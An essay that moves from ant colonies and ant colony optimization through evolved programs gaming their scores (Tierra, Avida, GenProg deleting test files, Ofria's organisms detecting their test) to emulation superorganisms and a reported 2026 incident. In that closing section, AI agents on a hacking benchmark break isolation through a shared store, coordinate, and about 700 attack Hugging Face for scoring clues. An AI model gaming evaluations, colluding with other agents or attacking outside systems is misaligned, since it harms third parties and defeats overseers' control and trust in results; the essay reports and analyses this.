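In 1991 the computer scientist Marco Dorigo and his colleagues turned trail following into a method for solving mathematical problems, which became known as ant colony optimization. Their standard example was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits each city in a set once and returns to the start. Checking every tour soon becomes impractical, since even 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours.

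The program places simulated ants in random cities and gives every link between two cities the same small amount of "pheromone", a stored number. It then repeats three operations.

- **Path choice.** Each ant builds a complete tour, one city at a time. It moves to an unvisited city with a probability proportional to τᵅ × (1/d)ᵝ, where τ is the pheromone on the link and d is its length. The exponents α and β set how much each of these matters.
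- **Deposit.** When all the ants have finished, each one adds Q/L to every link it used. L is the length of its tour and Q is a constant, so shorter tours leave more pheromone.
- **Evaporation.** Every link loses a fixed fraction, ρ, of the pheromone it held before the new deposits.

Bonabeau and colleagues give α = 1, β = 5 and ρ = 0.5 as typical values. Suppose an ant can go to a city 10 km away or one 20 km away, and the two links hold equal pheromone. The ant is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to choose the nearer city, so it goes there 97% of the time. But always going to the nearest city can force a long detour later. Links in shorter tours gain more pheromone, so if tours through the farther city keep turning out shorter, its link may come to hold 64 times as much as the other. Ants will then choose the farther city two times out of three.

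Deposit and evaporation keep this record up to date. If Q is 100, an ant that completes a tour of length 50 adds 2 units to each of its links, and a second ant that completes a tour of length 100 adds 1. A link that held 8 units loses 4 to evaporation and ends the round with 6 if only the first ant used it, 5 if only the second did, and 4 if neither did. After ten rounds without use, it holds less than 0.01 units. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that computer scientists had to make pheromone evaporate faster than is biologically plausible because their programs otherwise got stuck on mediocre solutions, as the ant colonies did when the short branch was added late.

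A later version, the MAX–MIN Ant System, also sets lower and upper limits on the pheromone on every link, so that no link becomes too weak for ants to try again or too strong for other links to compete with.

These programs also differ from biology in other ways. Each artificial ant has a record of the cities it has visited and the distances to the next ones. In the basic version, it deposits pheromone only after it has completed its tour and the program has measured it. On the bridge, nobody had to measure the branches, because the short one gained an advantage when ants came back from it sooner. The algorithm's designer decides what counts as a good solution, which makes the process more like breeding than natural selection, although the ants neither reproduce nor evolve. If a delivery firm entered distances but forgot road tolls, the algorithm would favour short routes even when their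 tolls were high, and adding more ants would not correct this.

The simplest version performs poorly on large problems. Competitive versions add ordinary search methods, such as swapping two cities in a finished tour to see whether it gets shorter. With these additions, according to Bonabeau and colleagues, the method was among the best general-purpose approaches to the travelling salesman problem in 2000 and the best available heuristic for some scheduling-like problems. It did worse than other methods on problems generated uniformly at random, possibly because good solutions to such problems have few parts in common, leaving no pattern for the pheromone to reinforce.

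The method is better suited to changing conditions. During a sudden two-minute surge of traffic in a simulated network, AntNet, a message-routing algorithm that uses the method, delivered as much data as the best competing algorithms, with much shorter average delays. It had alternative routes ready because it had never entirely stopped testing them. But Bonabeau and colleagues still wanted intensive tests on real networks.

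### Do colonies choose better than single ants?

The evidence on how accurately ant colonies choose nests comes mainly from the rock-dwelling ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*. It supports a narrower claim than the common one that colonies choose far more accurately than any single ant could.

When these ants need a new home, scouts look for sites. A scout that likes a site goes back and leads one nestmate to it, and the nestmate judges the site for itself. If it agrees, it recruits another ant in the same way. Good sites gain supporters faster than poor ones. Once a site has enough supporters, a quorum, the workers stop leading nestmates there one by one and carry them instead.

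Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, gave colonies and isolated ants a choice of either two or eight nests, half of them unsuitable. Colonies did equally well with two or eight. Isolated ants did much worse with eight, and Science News reported that they then picked a good nest only 50% of the time, no better than chance. They did worse because each had to inspect many more sites than a member of a colony, who typically visited one or two.

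A year later, in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) always offered *Temnothorax* ants two nests, one dark and one whose brightness they varied. The ants prefer dark nests. Colonies chose the darker nest more often than single ants when the two were similar, but single ants did better when the difference was large. In the easiest tests, single ants were right 90% of the time and colonies 80%, according to Yong (2013) in *Madness of Crowds*.

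Sasaki and colleagues explain both results by the same positive feedback. When two nests are similar, recruitment combines many uncertain judgements and amplifies the small difference between the nests. When one nest is obviously better, a single ant that visits both will notice. A colony, however, may reach a quorum at the worse nest if several scouts happen to find it before any of them has seen the better one, which is much the same failure as on the double bridge.

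Colonies also seem to resist a mistake that people and other animals often make, which is to find an option more attractive when a similar but inferior one is added. In an earlier experiment, reported in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies divided about equally between two nests, and adding an inferior nest that resembled one of them didn't change their preferences. One possible reason is that individual ants need not compare nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either accepts a site and recruits to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. These rules are enough to reproduce the colonies' choices.

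Colonies therefore do better than single workers when there are many options or when the options are hard to tell apart, and worse when one look at each option is enough to decide. The comparison is somewhat artificial, though. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that workers rarely make such decisions alone and did not evolve to do so.

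### Why ants cooperate

None of these mechanisms explains why an ant should work for the colony. Most workers never have offspring of their own, and natural selection ought to remove a trait that makes its bearers leave no descendants. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help another can spread if

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses and b is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Suppose helping leaves an animal with one fewer offspring and gives a relative three more. If the relative is a full sister, with r = 1/2, rb is 1.5 and the gene spreads, but if it is a first cousin, with r = 1/8, rb is only 0.375 and the gene doesn't spread.

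A sterile worker can therefore pass on genes through the relatives she helps to raise. If her mother mated with only one male, under ordinary genetics her siblings are as closely related to her as her own offspring would be. She then passes on more genes by staying in the nest if she can add more siblings there than the number of offspring she could raise alone. A defended nest with a food store may well make this possible.

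Male ants develop from unfertilised eggs, so full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4. Biologists once thought this explained why ants have sterile workers. But a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so the advantage of raising siblings rather than offspring disappears if she helps to raise equal numbers of sisters and brothers. Termites also have sterile workers, although their males develop from fertilised eggs.

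High relatedness doesn't remove every conflict. In many species workers can't mate but can still lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, compared with 1/4 to a son of the queen, so she would gain by laying. But if the queen mated with ten males who fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages only 0.15, so she does better if the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and the workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, which biologists call policing. Policing removes most of the benefit of laying, even though each worker would still gain if her own eggs survived.

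Once workers can reproduce only through the colony, selection among colonies can shape how they behave. Gordon has followed a population of about 300 harvester ant colonies in Arizona since 1985. She and her colleagues used DNA from about 250 of them to work out which colonies had founded which. The colonies with offspring tended to forage less on hot, dry days. They were saving water and could live on stored seeds, though Gordon had previously thought of them as unreliable. Offspring colonies also resembled their parents in which days they stayed in. Colonies thus meet Lewontin's three conditions, with a colony in place of an organism, because they vary, differ in reproductive success and pass on their differences.

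This gives some substance to an older idea. In 1911 the entomologist William Morton Wheeler described the ant colony as an organism, with the queen and males as its reproductive cells and the workers as the rest of its body. Theraulaz and Bonabeau rightly object that the comparison never explained how workers coordinate. It works better as a claim about selection, where a superorganism is a group whose members cooperate so closely that selection acts on the group as a unit. Biologists still argue about whether relatedness or competition between groups better explains how such groups arise, though many regard the two explanations as different ways of calculating the same result.

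### What the ant model assumes

The model assumes that members can get by on simple rules. These rules work because the colony's task divides into small pieces that need little judgement. Ants can do more than follow such rules, since a lone *Temnothorax* worker can compare two nests and sometimes does so better than her colony. When members can judge the whole problem themselves, copying each other may make their judgement worse.

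It also assumes that signals are local. Perna's ants responded to pheromone within about a centimetre, and harvester ants respond to ants that touch them. A colony organised this way has no central member whose loss would stop it. But no member can see the whole colony either, so army ants walking in a circle can't tell that their trail leads nowhere.

Finally, the members must share a reproductive fate. Simulated ants meet this condition automatically, because they have no offspring and do whatever the program specifies. Real ants needed relatedness, sterility and policing to meet it. Writers can simply give a shared fate to a fictional species such as the Zerg. But when members of a group can be copied separately, as AI agents can, a variant that does less for the group may still leave more copies. Barricelli's parasites spread in this way and harmed the groups of numbers they lived in.

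## Programs that evolved in unintended directions (1990–2020)

Barricelli's parasites were short strings of numbers, but by 1990 researchers could evolve whole programs and trace every ancestor of the survivors. In some experiments, a person wrote a scoring rule that determined which programs got copied. In others, the programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Both kinds of experiment produced results that the designers had neither asked for nor expected.

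### Evolution with and without a score

A genetic algorithm is a procedure for breeding solutions to a problem. To make a legged robot walk, for example, an engineer might run this loop:

1. Generate 100 control programs at random.
2. Score each program by how far the robot walks before it falls.
3. Copy the best 20 five times each and discard the rest.
4. Mutate the copies by changing a few instructions at random. (Many versions also combine parts of two parents.)
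5. Go back to step 2.

The scoring rule in step 2 is the fitness function, because it determines how many copies a program leaves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares selecting programs this way to breeding horses. The engineer doesn't have to know how the robot should move its legs, only how to measure good walking. More recent systems use the same loop but have language models propose the changes.

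In other experiments, programs evolve by natural selection. Each program contains the instructions for copying itself, and programs that copy themselves faster or survive longer become more common. The researcher decides what the instructions do, how much memory there is and when programs die, but doesn't rank the programs or pick parents.

### Tierra's parasites

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built a system of this kind called Tierra. He explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that he thought a fixed scoring rule made evolution a dead end and wanted programs to be "free to invent their own fitness functions".

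Tierra is a computer simulated in software, with its own machine language of 32 instructions. Its memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a stretch of that memory and gets short turns on the processor. When programs fill 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts killing them, generally the oldest first, although programs that make many errors die sooner.

Ray wrote a single 80-instruction program, called the ancestor, that did nothing except reproduce. It found its own beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory of that size. Then it copied itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and the copy began to run as a separate program.

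Variation came from three sources. Tierra flipped a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flipped a bit once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 of the ancestor's offspring contained a copying error. Finally, instructions sometimes gave slightly wrong results, such as adding two instead of one to a number.

The first parasites could arise from one flipped bit. Tierran programs mark places in their code with short patterns of 0s and 1s. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying procedure and 1110 marked the end of the program. If a mutation turned 1100 into 1110, the program located its own end at the start of its copying procedure. It then calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying procedure.

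That offspring could not reproduce alone. But when a Tierran program calls a procedure, the computer searches a few hundred instructions in both directions for the matching pattern, even beyond the program's own boundary. Ray had prevented programs from overwriting each other, but he let them read and run each other's code. The short program could therefore use a neighbour's copying procedure, and it had 44% less to copy than its neighbour. When such parasites became common and hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying code within reach and died. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

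Ray found a series of other types over about a billion executed instructions.

| Length of program | How it reproduced |
|---|---|
| 80 | The ancestor, which copied itself |
| 45 | Parasite that ran a neighbour's copying code |
| 79 | Host that resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite that could live on the resistant hosts |
| 80 (19 instructions different from the ancestor) | "Hyper-parasite" that made parasites copy it |
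| 61 | Cooperator that could reproduce only beside a similar program |
| 27 | Cheater that exploited the cooperators |

When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's location and length, stored in its processor, with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Ray thought this relatedness allowed cooperation to evolve, much as it does in ants. The cooperators saved space by sharing markers with their neighbours. Cheaters then settled between them and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next.

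According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but these complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. Ray hadn't planned the parasites, but they depended on his decisions to let programs run each other's code and to have the computer search beyond a program's boundary.

Programs also became more efficient. The smallest that could copy itself had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with the ancestor's 839. In a very long run, a program of 36 instructions evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use. Programs in Tierra kept only what helped them reproduce, like the von Neumann machine in the earlier example that loses its useful device, although Tierra's ancestor had no such device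 to lose. A later experiment in another system, Avida, was closer to that example. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reports that when researchers implemented von Neumann's design there, it tended to degenerate into a program that simply copied itself.

### Avida and the need for intermediate steps

Self-copying programs can keep a useful function if it helps them reproduce. Ray proposed rewarding useful work with processor time, and Avida does this. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test how a complicated ability can evolve.

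The ancestor of the Avida programs had 50 instructions. Fifteen made it reproduce and the other 35 did nothing. Each population had 3,600 programs. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logical functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logical operation in Avida's language is "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nand operations. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

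EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 populations where only EQU was rewarded, even though these produced more variants on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). The researchers also removed the reward for one or two simpler functions at a time, in 36 combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, including at least one under every combination. So the evolution of EQU depended on rewarding some simpler functions, but not any particular one.

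There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so a population that tests 20 million of them has almost no chance of reaching EQU in a single step. When simpler functions earn a reward, selection preserves them and later mutations can build on them. In the most closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and it also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions.

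Some of the steps were harmful. In that population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed one of the simpler functions and more than halved the program's fitness. Only two individuals carried this version, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been necessary. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

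In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one function that the parent could perform, because the old and new functions used some of the same instructions. The researchers set the rewards but did not specify how programs should perform each function, and the successful programs used anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions for EQU.

Lenski and colleagues defend rewarding stepping stones, which one could see as rigging the experiment, on the grounds that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. They say the runs without those rewards confirm this. The result also limits what to expect from evolving software in general, because a complex ability that would be very useful once complete may still never evolve if no intermediate step is rewarded.

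### Getting what the score measures

Engineers who use genetic algorithms often want something hard to measure, so they score something easier to measure. Karl Sims did this in 1994, when he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and he selected for average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

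The score favoured tall creatures because falling over counted as movement. If a creature 10 metres tall, with its centre halfway up, topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves 5 metres sideways. Over 10 seconds, that averages 0.5 metres per second without a step. A creature twice as tall would score twice as much. Sims removed this advantage by letting creatures settle before he measured their speed.

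A correction can create a new loophole, as Peter Krcah found when he bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced tall poles with heavy tops, which kicked off and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

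Automated program repair usually scores a repaired program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers evaluated GenProg, a system that evolves such repairs, on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers in separate files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the faulty tests then gave every candidate a perfect score.

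Lehman and colleagues collected many similar cases, including these four.

| What the researchers wanted | What they selected for | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A new stable structure for carbon | Low energy in a physics model | All the atoms in the same place |
| Brakes that stop an aircraft gently on a ship | Low forces in a simulation | A force so large that the computer recorded it as zero |
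| Networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ate every second item, because food and poison alternated |
| A good player of five-in-a-row | Winning games | A first move so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory |

Random changes produced a variant that scored well, and the loop copied it, so none of these programs had to represent the score or intend to cheat. Exploits are often simpler than the intended solution. For example, a creature can fall over without coordinating its limbs, so early in a run random changes are more likely to produce one that scores well by falling than one that scores well by walking.

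### Circuits and organisms that depended on the test

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a low tone from a high one. He used a real chip, with connections that software could rearrange, instead of a simulation. McDaniel's slides about the experiment, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describe the test as five half-second tones at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in random order. Each new design had an average of 2.7 mutations, at a rate of 0.15% per bit, which implies about 1,800 bits per design.

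After 5,000 generations, a circuit distinguished the tones perfectly. Thompson then disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, and the circuit performed worse. Those parts apparently affected the rest through subtle electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also relied on peculiarities of that chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson had selected circuits for their performance on one chip in one room, so failing elsewhere did not reduce a design's chance of being selected.

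Thompson had wanted evolution to go beyond conventional design. In the abstract of *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he describes the result as a highly efficient circuit with a richer structure. The experiment succeeded, but an engineer who needed a thousand identical tone detectors could not have used the circuit.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, ran into a harder problem while working on a study published in 2001. He wanted to know how organisms (the self-copying programs) evolve to withstand mutations, so he needed to stop them from just copying themselves faster. He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

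Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test he used to select for slow reproduction always gave organisms the same inputs. The survivors carried code that stopped reproduction when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test but reproduced quickly outside it.

He then made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. Reproduction rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has an even chance of passing the test. If ten such mutants arise independently, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each family line and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

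The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) argues that any controls on evolving AI would become a selection pressure, and that the systems would find ways around them. Ofria's first two attempts fit that argument, but his third does not. But he could inspect every organism and its ancestry and immediately delete any organism, an advantage that may be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

### Flawed scores and unwritten goals

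In the scored experiments, people controlled reproduction throughout. Sims's creatures left offspring only if his program selected them, yet the population still evolved away from what he wanted. The same happened with the sheep whose horns shrank although the shepherd favoured long ones. But Sims could correct the score and rerun the program, and he eventually got creatures that walked and swam.

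The closest thing to a goal in Tierra was leaving more copies, and how a program could do that depended on the other programs. Programs that lacked the copying procedure had an advantage among hosts but died out without them. Each new type changed the conditions for the rest, so programs behaved as if they had goals that nobody had written. Parasitism wasn't a distorted version of something Ray had asked for, and there was no score for him to correct. To change the programs' behavior, he would have needed new rules for the environment or direct control over which programs reproduced.

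Ofria's experiment combined the two, because his organisms reproduced by themselves while he acted as a breeder by removing some of the mutants. The flaw was in his test, but the pressure to exploit it came from open competition, since organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants whether or not he wanted them to.

Selecting programs by score can also favour traits that the score doesn't measure. Programs evolved by a genetic algorithm often fill up with junk code that does nothing. Suppose a program has 50 essential instructions and every copy suffers one random change. Without junk, the change always hits an essential instruction, but with 150 junk instructions added, it does so only a quarter of the time. Both programs get the same score, but the longer one leaves more working offspring. The junk slows the computer down. It also slows improvement, because most changes no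 longer affect what the program does.

Unintended results can be useful. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light, expecting a well-known design that steers smoothly. Many of the robots instead spun towards the light in loops. This looked inefficient, but it still worked at high speeds, where the expected design failed, and the robots were less likely to get stuck in corners.

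### Why these systems did not run away

Tierra's programs did not spread to other computers. Ray had chosen a virtual machine partly because he worried that evolving machine code could produce viruses that were hard to eradicate. Tierran programs run only in Tierra's own language, so a real computer treats them as data, like the text in a word processor. Ray also thought existing viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how hard escape would be for programs that can act on real systems. GenProg's candidates, for example, could delete real files because they ran on the system that stored them.

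Many digital populations also stopped producing anything new. When Ray favoured small programs, their length fell to 22, 27 or 30 instructions, depending on the run, and stayed there however long he continued. In longer runs that favoured no particular size, programs remained near the ancestor's length for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800. He did not see them move beyond that range.

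Selection itself may be one reason programs evolved in unintended directions. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which digital organisms could evolve their own mutation rate, and the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that stops mutating does better for a while, but it can no longer adapt.

Ray called Tierra's evolution open-ended, meaning that it could keep producing novelty. Stepney uses a stricter definition, under which a system must keep producing new kinds of parts and behaviour, which change the range of what is possible. New combinations of existing kinds don't count. She calls this "extremely hard to achieve" and concludes that nobody has yet built virtual life that meets all her requirements, although some systems may be partly alive. The obstacles she lists include fixed rules and very simple simulated worlds. Avida shows this difficulty on a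 small scale, because a program that performs all nine rewarded functions has no further task to gain from. If poor environments are the main problem, the fact that Tierra and Avida stalled is weaker evidence that software in a richer environment would stall too.

We can't estimate from the published cases how often evolution goes in an unintended direction. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 "greatest hits". Nobody counted the runs in which a genetic algorithm did what its designer wanted. But surprises also go unreported, since researchers usually fix a faulty score and publish only the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised. The Avida study is more useful than the anecdotes for estimating frequencies, because it reports both the populations that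 evolved EQU and those that failed to.

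## The Zerg, digital superorganisms and groups of AI agents (1998–2026)

Tierra's parasites did things that Ray never planned, but they stayed inside his simulated computer. In *StarCraft*, a strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, an engineered species gets loose and destroys its makers. The story relies on several assumptions about collective behaviour that don't hold for ants and may or may not hold for groups of AI agents.

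### The Zerg and their makers

Players of *StarCraft* command human colonists, the technologically advanced Protoss, or the Zerg, insect-like aliens whose soldiers and buildings are all alive. According to the StarCraft Wiki, the Zerg began as small, worm-like creatures on a world of ash. The Xel'Naga, an ancient spacefaring species, found them and altered their genes to speed up their evolution. The Zerg became parasites that burrowed into larger animals, took control of them and absorbed their genes. They took over only the most advanced species and wiped out the others. Within a few generations, the first species they absorbed had changed beyond recognition, which shocked the Xel'Naga.

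The Xel'Naga had watched the Protoss fall into civil war through pride. To prevent this among the Zerg, they created the Overmind, a single intelligence that ruled the whole species. It gave orders through cerebrates, giant larvae that each controlled a brood. When the Overmind noticed its makers' ships in orbit, it cut the mental link they used to observe it, then attacked. The Zerg overran the fleet within hours. The Overmind absorbed thousands of Xel'Naga and their knowledge of genetics, then set out to absorb the Protoss as well.

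According to the StarCraft Wiki, the core of this story comes from the game's 1998 manual. In that version, the Xel'Naga breed the Zerg to adapt quickly and give them a ruler to keep them orderly. The Xel'Naga lose control of the Zerg when the ruler's urge to consume extends to its creators.

The sequels, released between 2010 and 2015, changed the cause of the attack. A renegade Xel'Naga called Amon creates the Overmind as a weapon, with an unbreakable directive to absorb the Protoss. When the other Xel'Naga discover his plans, Amon draws the Overmind's attention to their ships. The attack is thus one designer's hidden plan rather than an accident of evolution. To prevent it, the Xel'Naga needed to watch each other instead of watching the Zerg more closely, as in the 1998 version.

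The later story does keep one unintended development. The Overmind knows that Amon means to exterminate the Zerg once they have served their purpose. It can't rebel, but it finds gaps in its compulsions. It captures a human, Sarah Kerrigan, and lets her keep enough independence to lead the Zerg after its death.

### How the Zerg differ from ants

According to the wiki, *The Real Science of StarCraft II* judged the Overmind's control of the Zerg to be a reasonable idea because insects on Earth behave similarly. That comparison is wrong about control, because an ant colony has nothing like an Overmind.

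| | Zerg | Ants | Copies of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directs the members | The Overmind, through cerebrates | Local contacts and traces | Instructions, which can differ for every copy |
| Where new traits come from | Deliberate absorption of other species | Random mutation | Training, editing and shared files |
| Why members serve the group | They cannot oppose the Overmind | Relatedness, policing and selection among colonies | Training and instructions, if they do at all |

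Central command gives the Zerg a weakness that ants lack. When the Overmind dies, the Zerg around it rampage and the rest split into warring factions. An expedition from Earth later captures its successor and gains control of several broods. Nobody could take over an ant colony by capturing one ant, since even the queen gives no orders.

The Overmind also picks traits it wants from other species and gives them to the Zerg. An ant colony can't decide that a beetle's shell would be useful and give it to its workers, because it depends on chance mutations in its own line. The Overmind is therefore a breeder, and the Zerg remain under a breeder's control even after their makers are gone. In this respect they are closer than ants to evolvable AI, which could also acquire traits by design.

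The Zerg depart most from biology in having a single will. They are biologically incapable of opposing the Overmind, so they have no conflicts of interest to settle. Ant workers do have such conflicts, and any unity in their colony comes from policing and from selection among colonies.

Software can have some of the Zerg's advantages without their unity. A computer can make exact copies of a model, and an ability that one copy acquires can spread to the others quickly. Suppose that one of 1,000 agents spends ten hours working out how to do a task and writes down the method, and that each of the others needs a minute to read it. The group then spends about 27 hours in total, instead of the 10,000 it would take if every agent solved the problem alone. (If the method is wrong, the mistake spreads just as fast.)

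Copies of a model don't have to share a single will, since two copies can receive opposite instructions. Copying also doesn't create a drive to expand. The Zerg have that drive because their writers gave it to them. A population of programs can grow without that drive, as Tierra's did, but only if the programs can copy themselves or somebody keeps copying them.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, a researcher then visiting the Singularity Institute, gave a reason to expect that some digital minds would nevertheless act as one. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His definition depends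 on the members' motives, whereas biologists usually define a superorganism by whether selection acts on the group as a unit. He argued that competition would produce groups whose members are willing to make this sacrifice.

It starts from what a group could gain if its members accepted deletion.

- **Peak performance.** People work much better when they are rested and alert. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.
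- **Experiments.** A group could try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, use the most successful as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.
- **Trust.** Testers could examine a saved state exhaustively to learn its loyalties. Every copy would start with the same loyalties, and deletion after a limited time would remove it before its values could drift.

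An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape all this. Shulman thought others would accept it. Some people believe they would survive as long as someone psychologically continuous with them did, and they might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people would die for a cause, and might do so repeatedly if copies remained to carry on their projects.

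The selection pressure comes from the market. Cheap copying would increase the supply of workers until an emulation's wage only just covered the rent of its hardware. Suppose the hardware costs $10 an hour and an ordinary emulation produces $10 of work an hour. If members of a superorganism produce $12 on the same hardware, it is profitable to keep adding copies of them until the rent approaches $12, which ordinary emulations can't afford. A government could ban the practice, but in an economy that doubles in weeks, countries that allowed it could soon overpower those that didn't.

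Members of a superorganism would also have little reason to cheat each other. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so under Hamilton's rule a gene-like instruction to help would spread whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Regularly deleting members and restarting them from one saved state also protects the group, because a copy that turns selfish leaves no selfish successors. In Tierra, by contrast, cheaters spread because their offspring inherited whatever made them cheat.

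Shulman saw serious dangers in this. A ruler could staff an army and police force with copies of one trusted mind and assign a watcher to every resident, which would make a permanent dictatorship possible. Superorganisms might also start wars that people would avoid. In his example, a country can destroy its rival with a first strike but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals who value their lives would see this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could regard it as an ordinary round of deletion and replacement.

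But the same loyalty could make agreements easier to enforce. Two countries that distrust each other could send inspection teams made up of copies from both sides, and regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take either side's secrets home. Shulman thought this might allow a worldwide authority to form and end the competition before it replaced human values with whatever was most productive. He advised choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, since their values might spread widely.

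### Would copies of a language model behave this way?

Copies of a language model share the same weights, and companies start and stop them constantly, so the technical conditions already exist. But the selection pressure to accept deletion is much weaker than in Shulman's market, where willingness is valuable because a worker might otherwise refuse. Companies end a language model's runs without asking for its consent, so a model that accepts this has little advantage over its rivals. If some models began to resist shutdown, developers would have a reason to prefer the others, but that would be breeding rather than market selection among independent workers.

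Copies of a language model also have less in common than copies of an emulated person would. Each copy of the person would start with the same memories, friends and commitments, but a language-model agent gets much of its purpose from its instructions. A company could therefore run one copy as a buyer's agent and another as a seller's agent, and they would bargain against each other.

An agent's conduct during a run usually has no effect on how many copies of the model people make. An agent's sacrifice could therefore help its group without making such behaviour more common. Selection could act only if a group's success affected which models people later built or used. For example, developers might train new models on the records of successful groups, or customers might choose models that work well in teams.

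Shulman's method for keeping values stable also has a gap when applied to these systems. Starting a fresh copy from the same weights resets the agent but doesn't erase the notes that earlier agents left where the new one can read them.

### A shared board and 1,200 agents

This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in the store, and it used a folder's name to ask other agents for ideas.

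Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about how the test calculated scores. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model.

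The group soon had something like managers. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger computing budget, and the founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to this agent. Agents also developed rules for shared equipment, using words such as HOLD and VETO, but the rules worked unevenly. One agent invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

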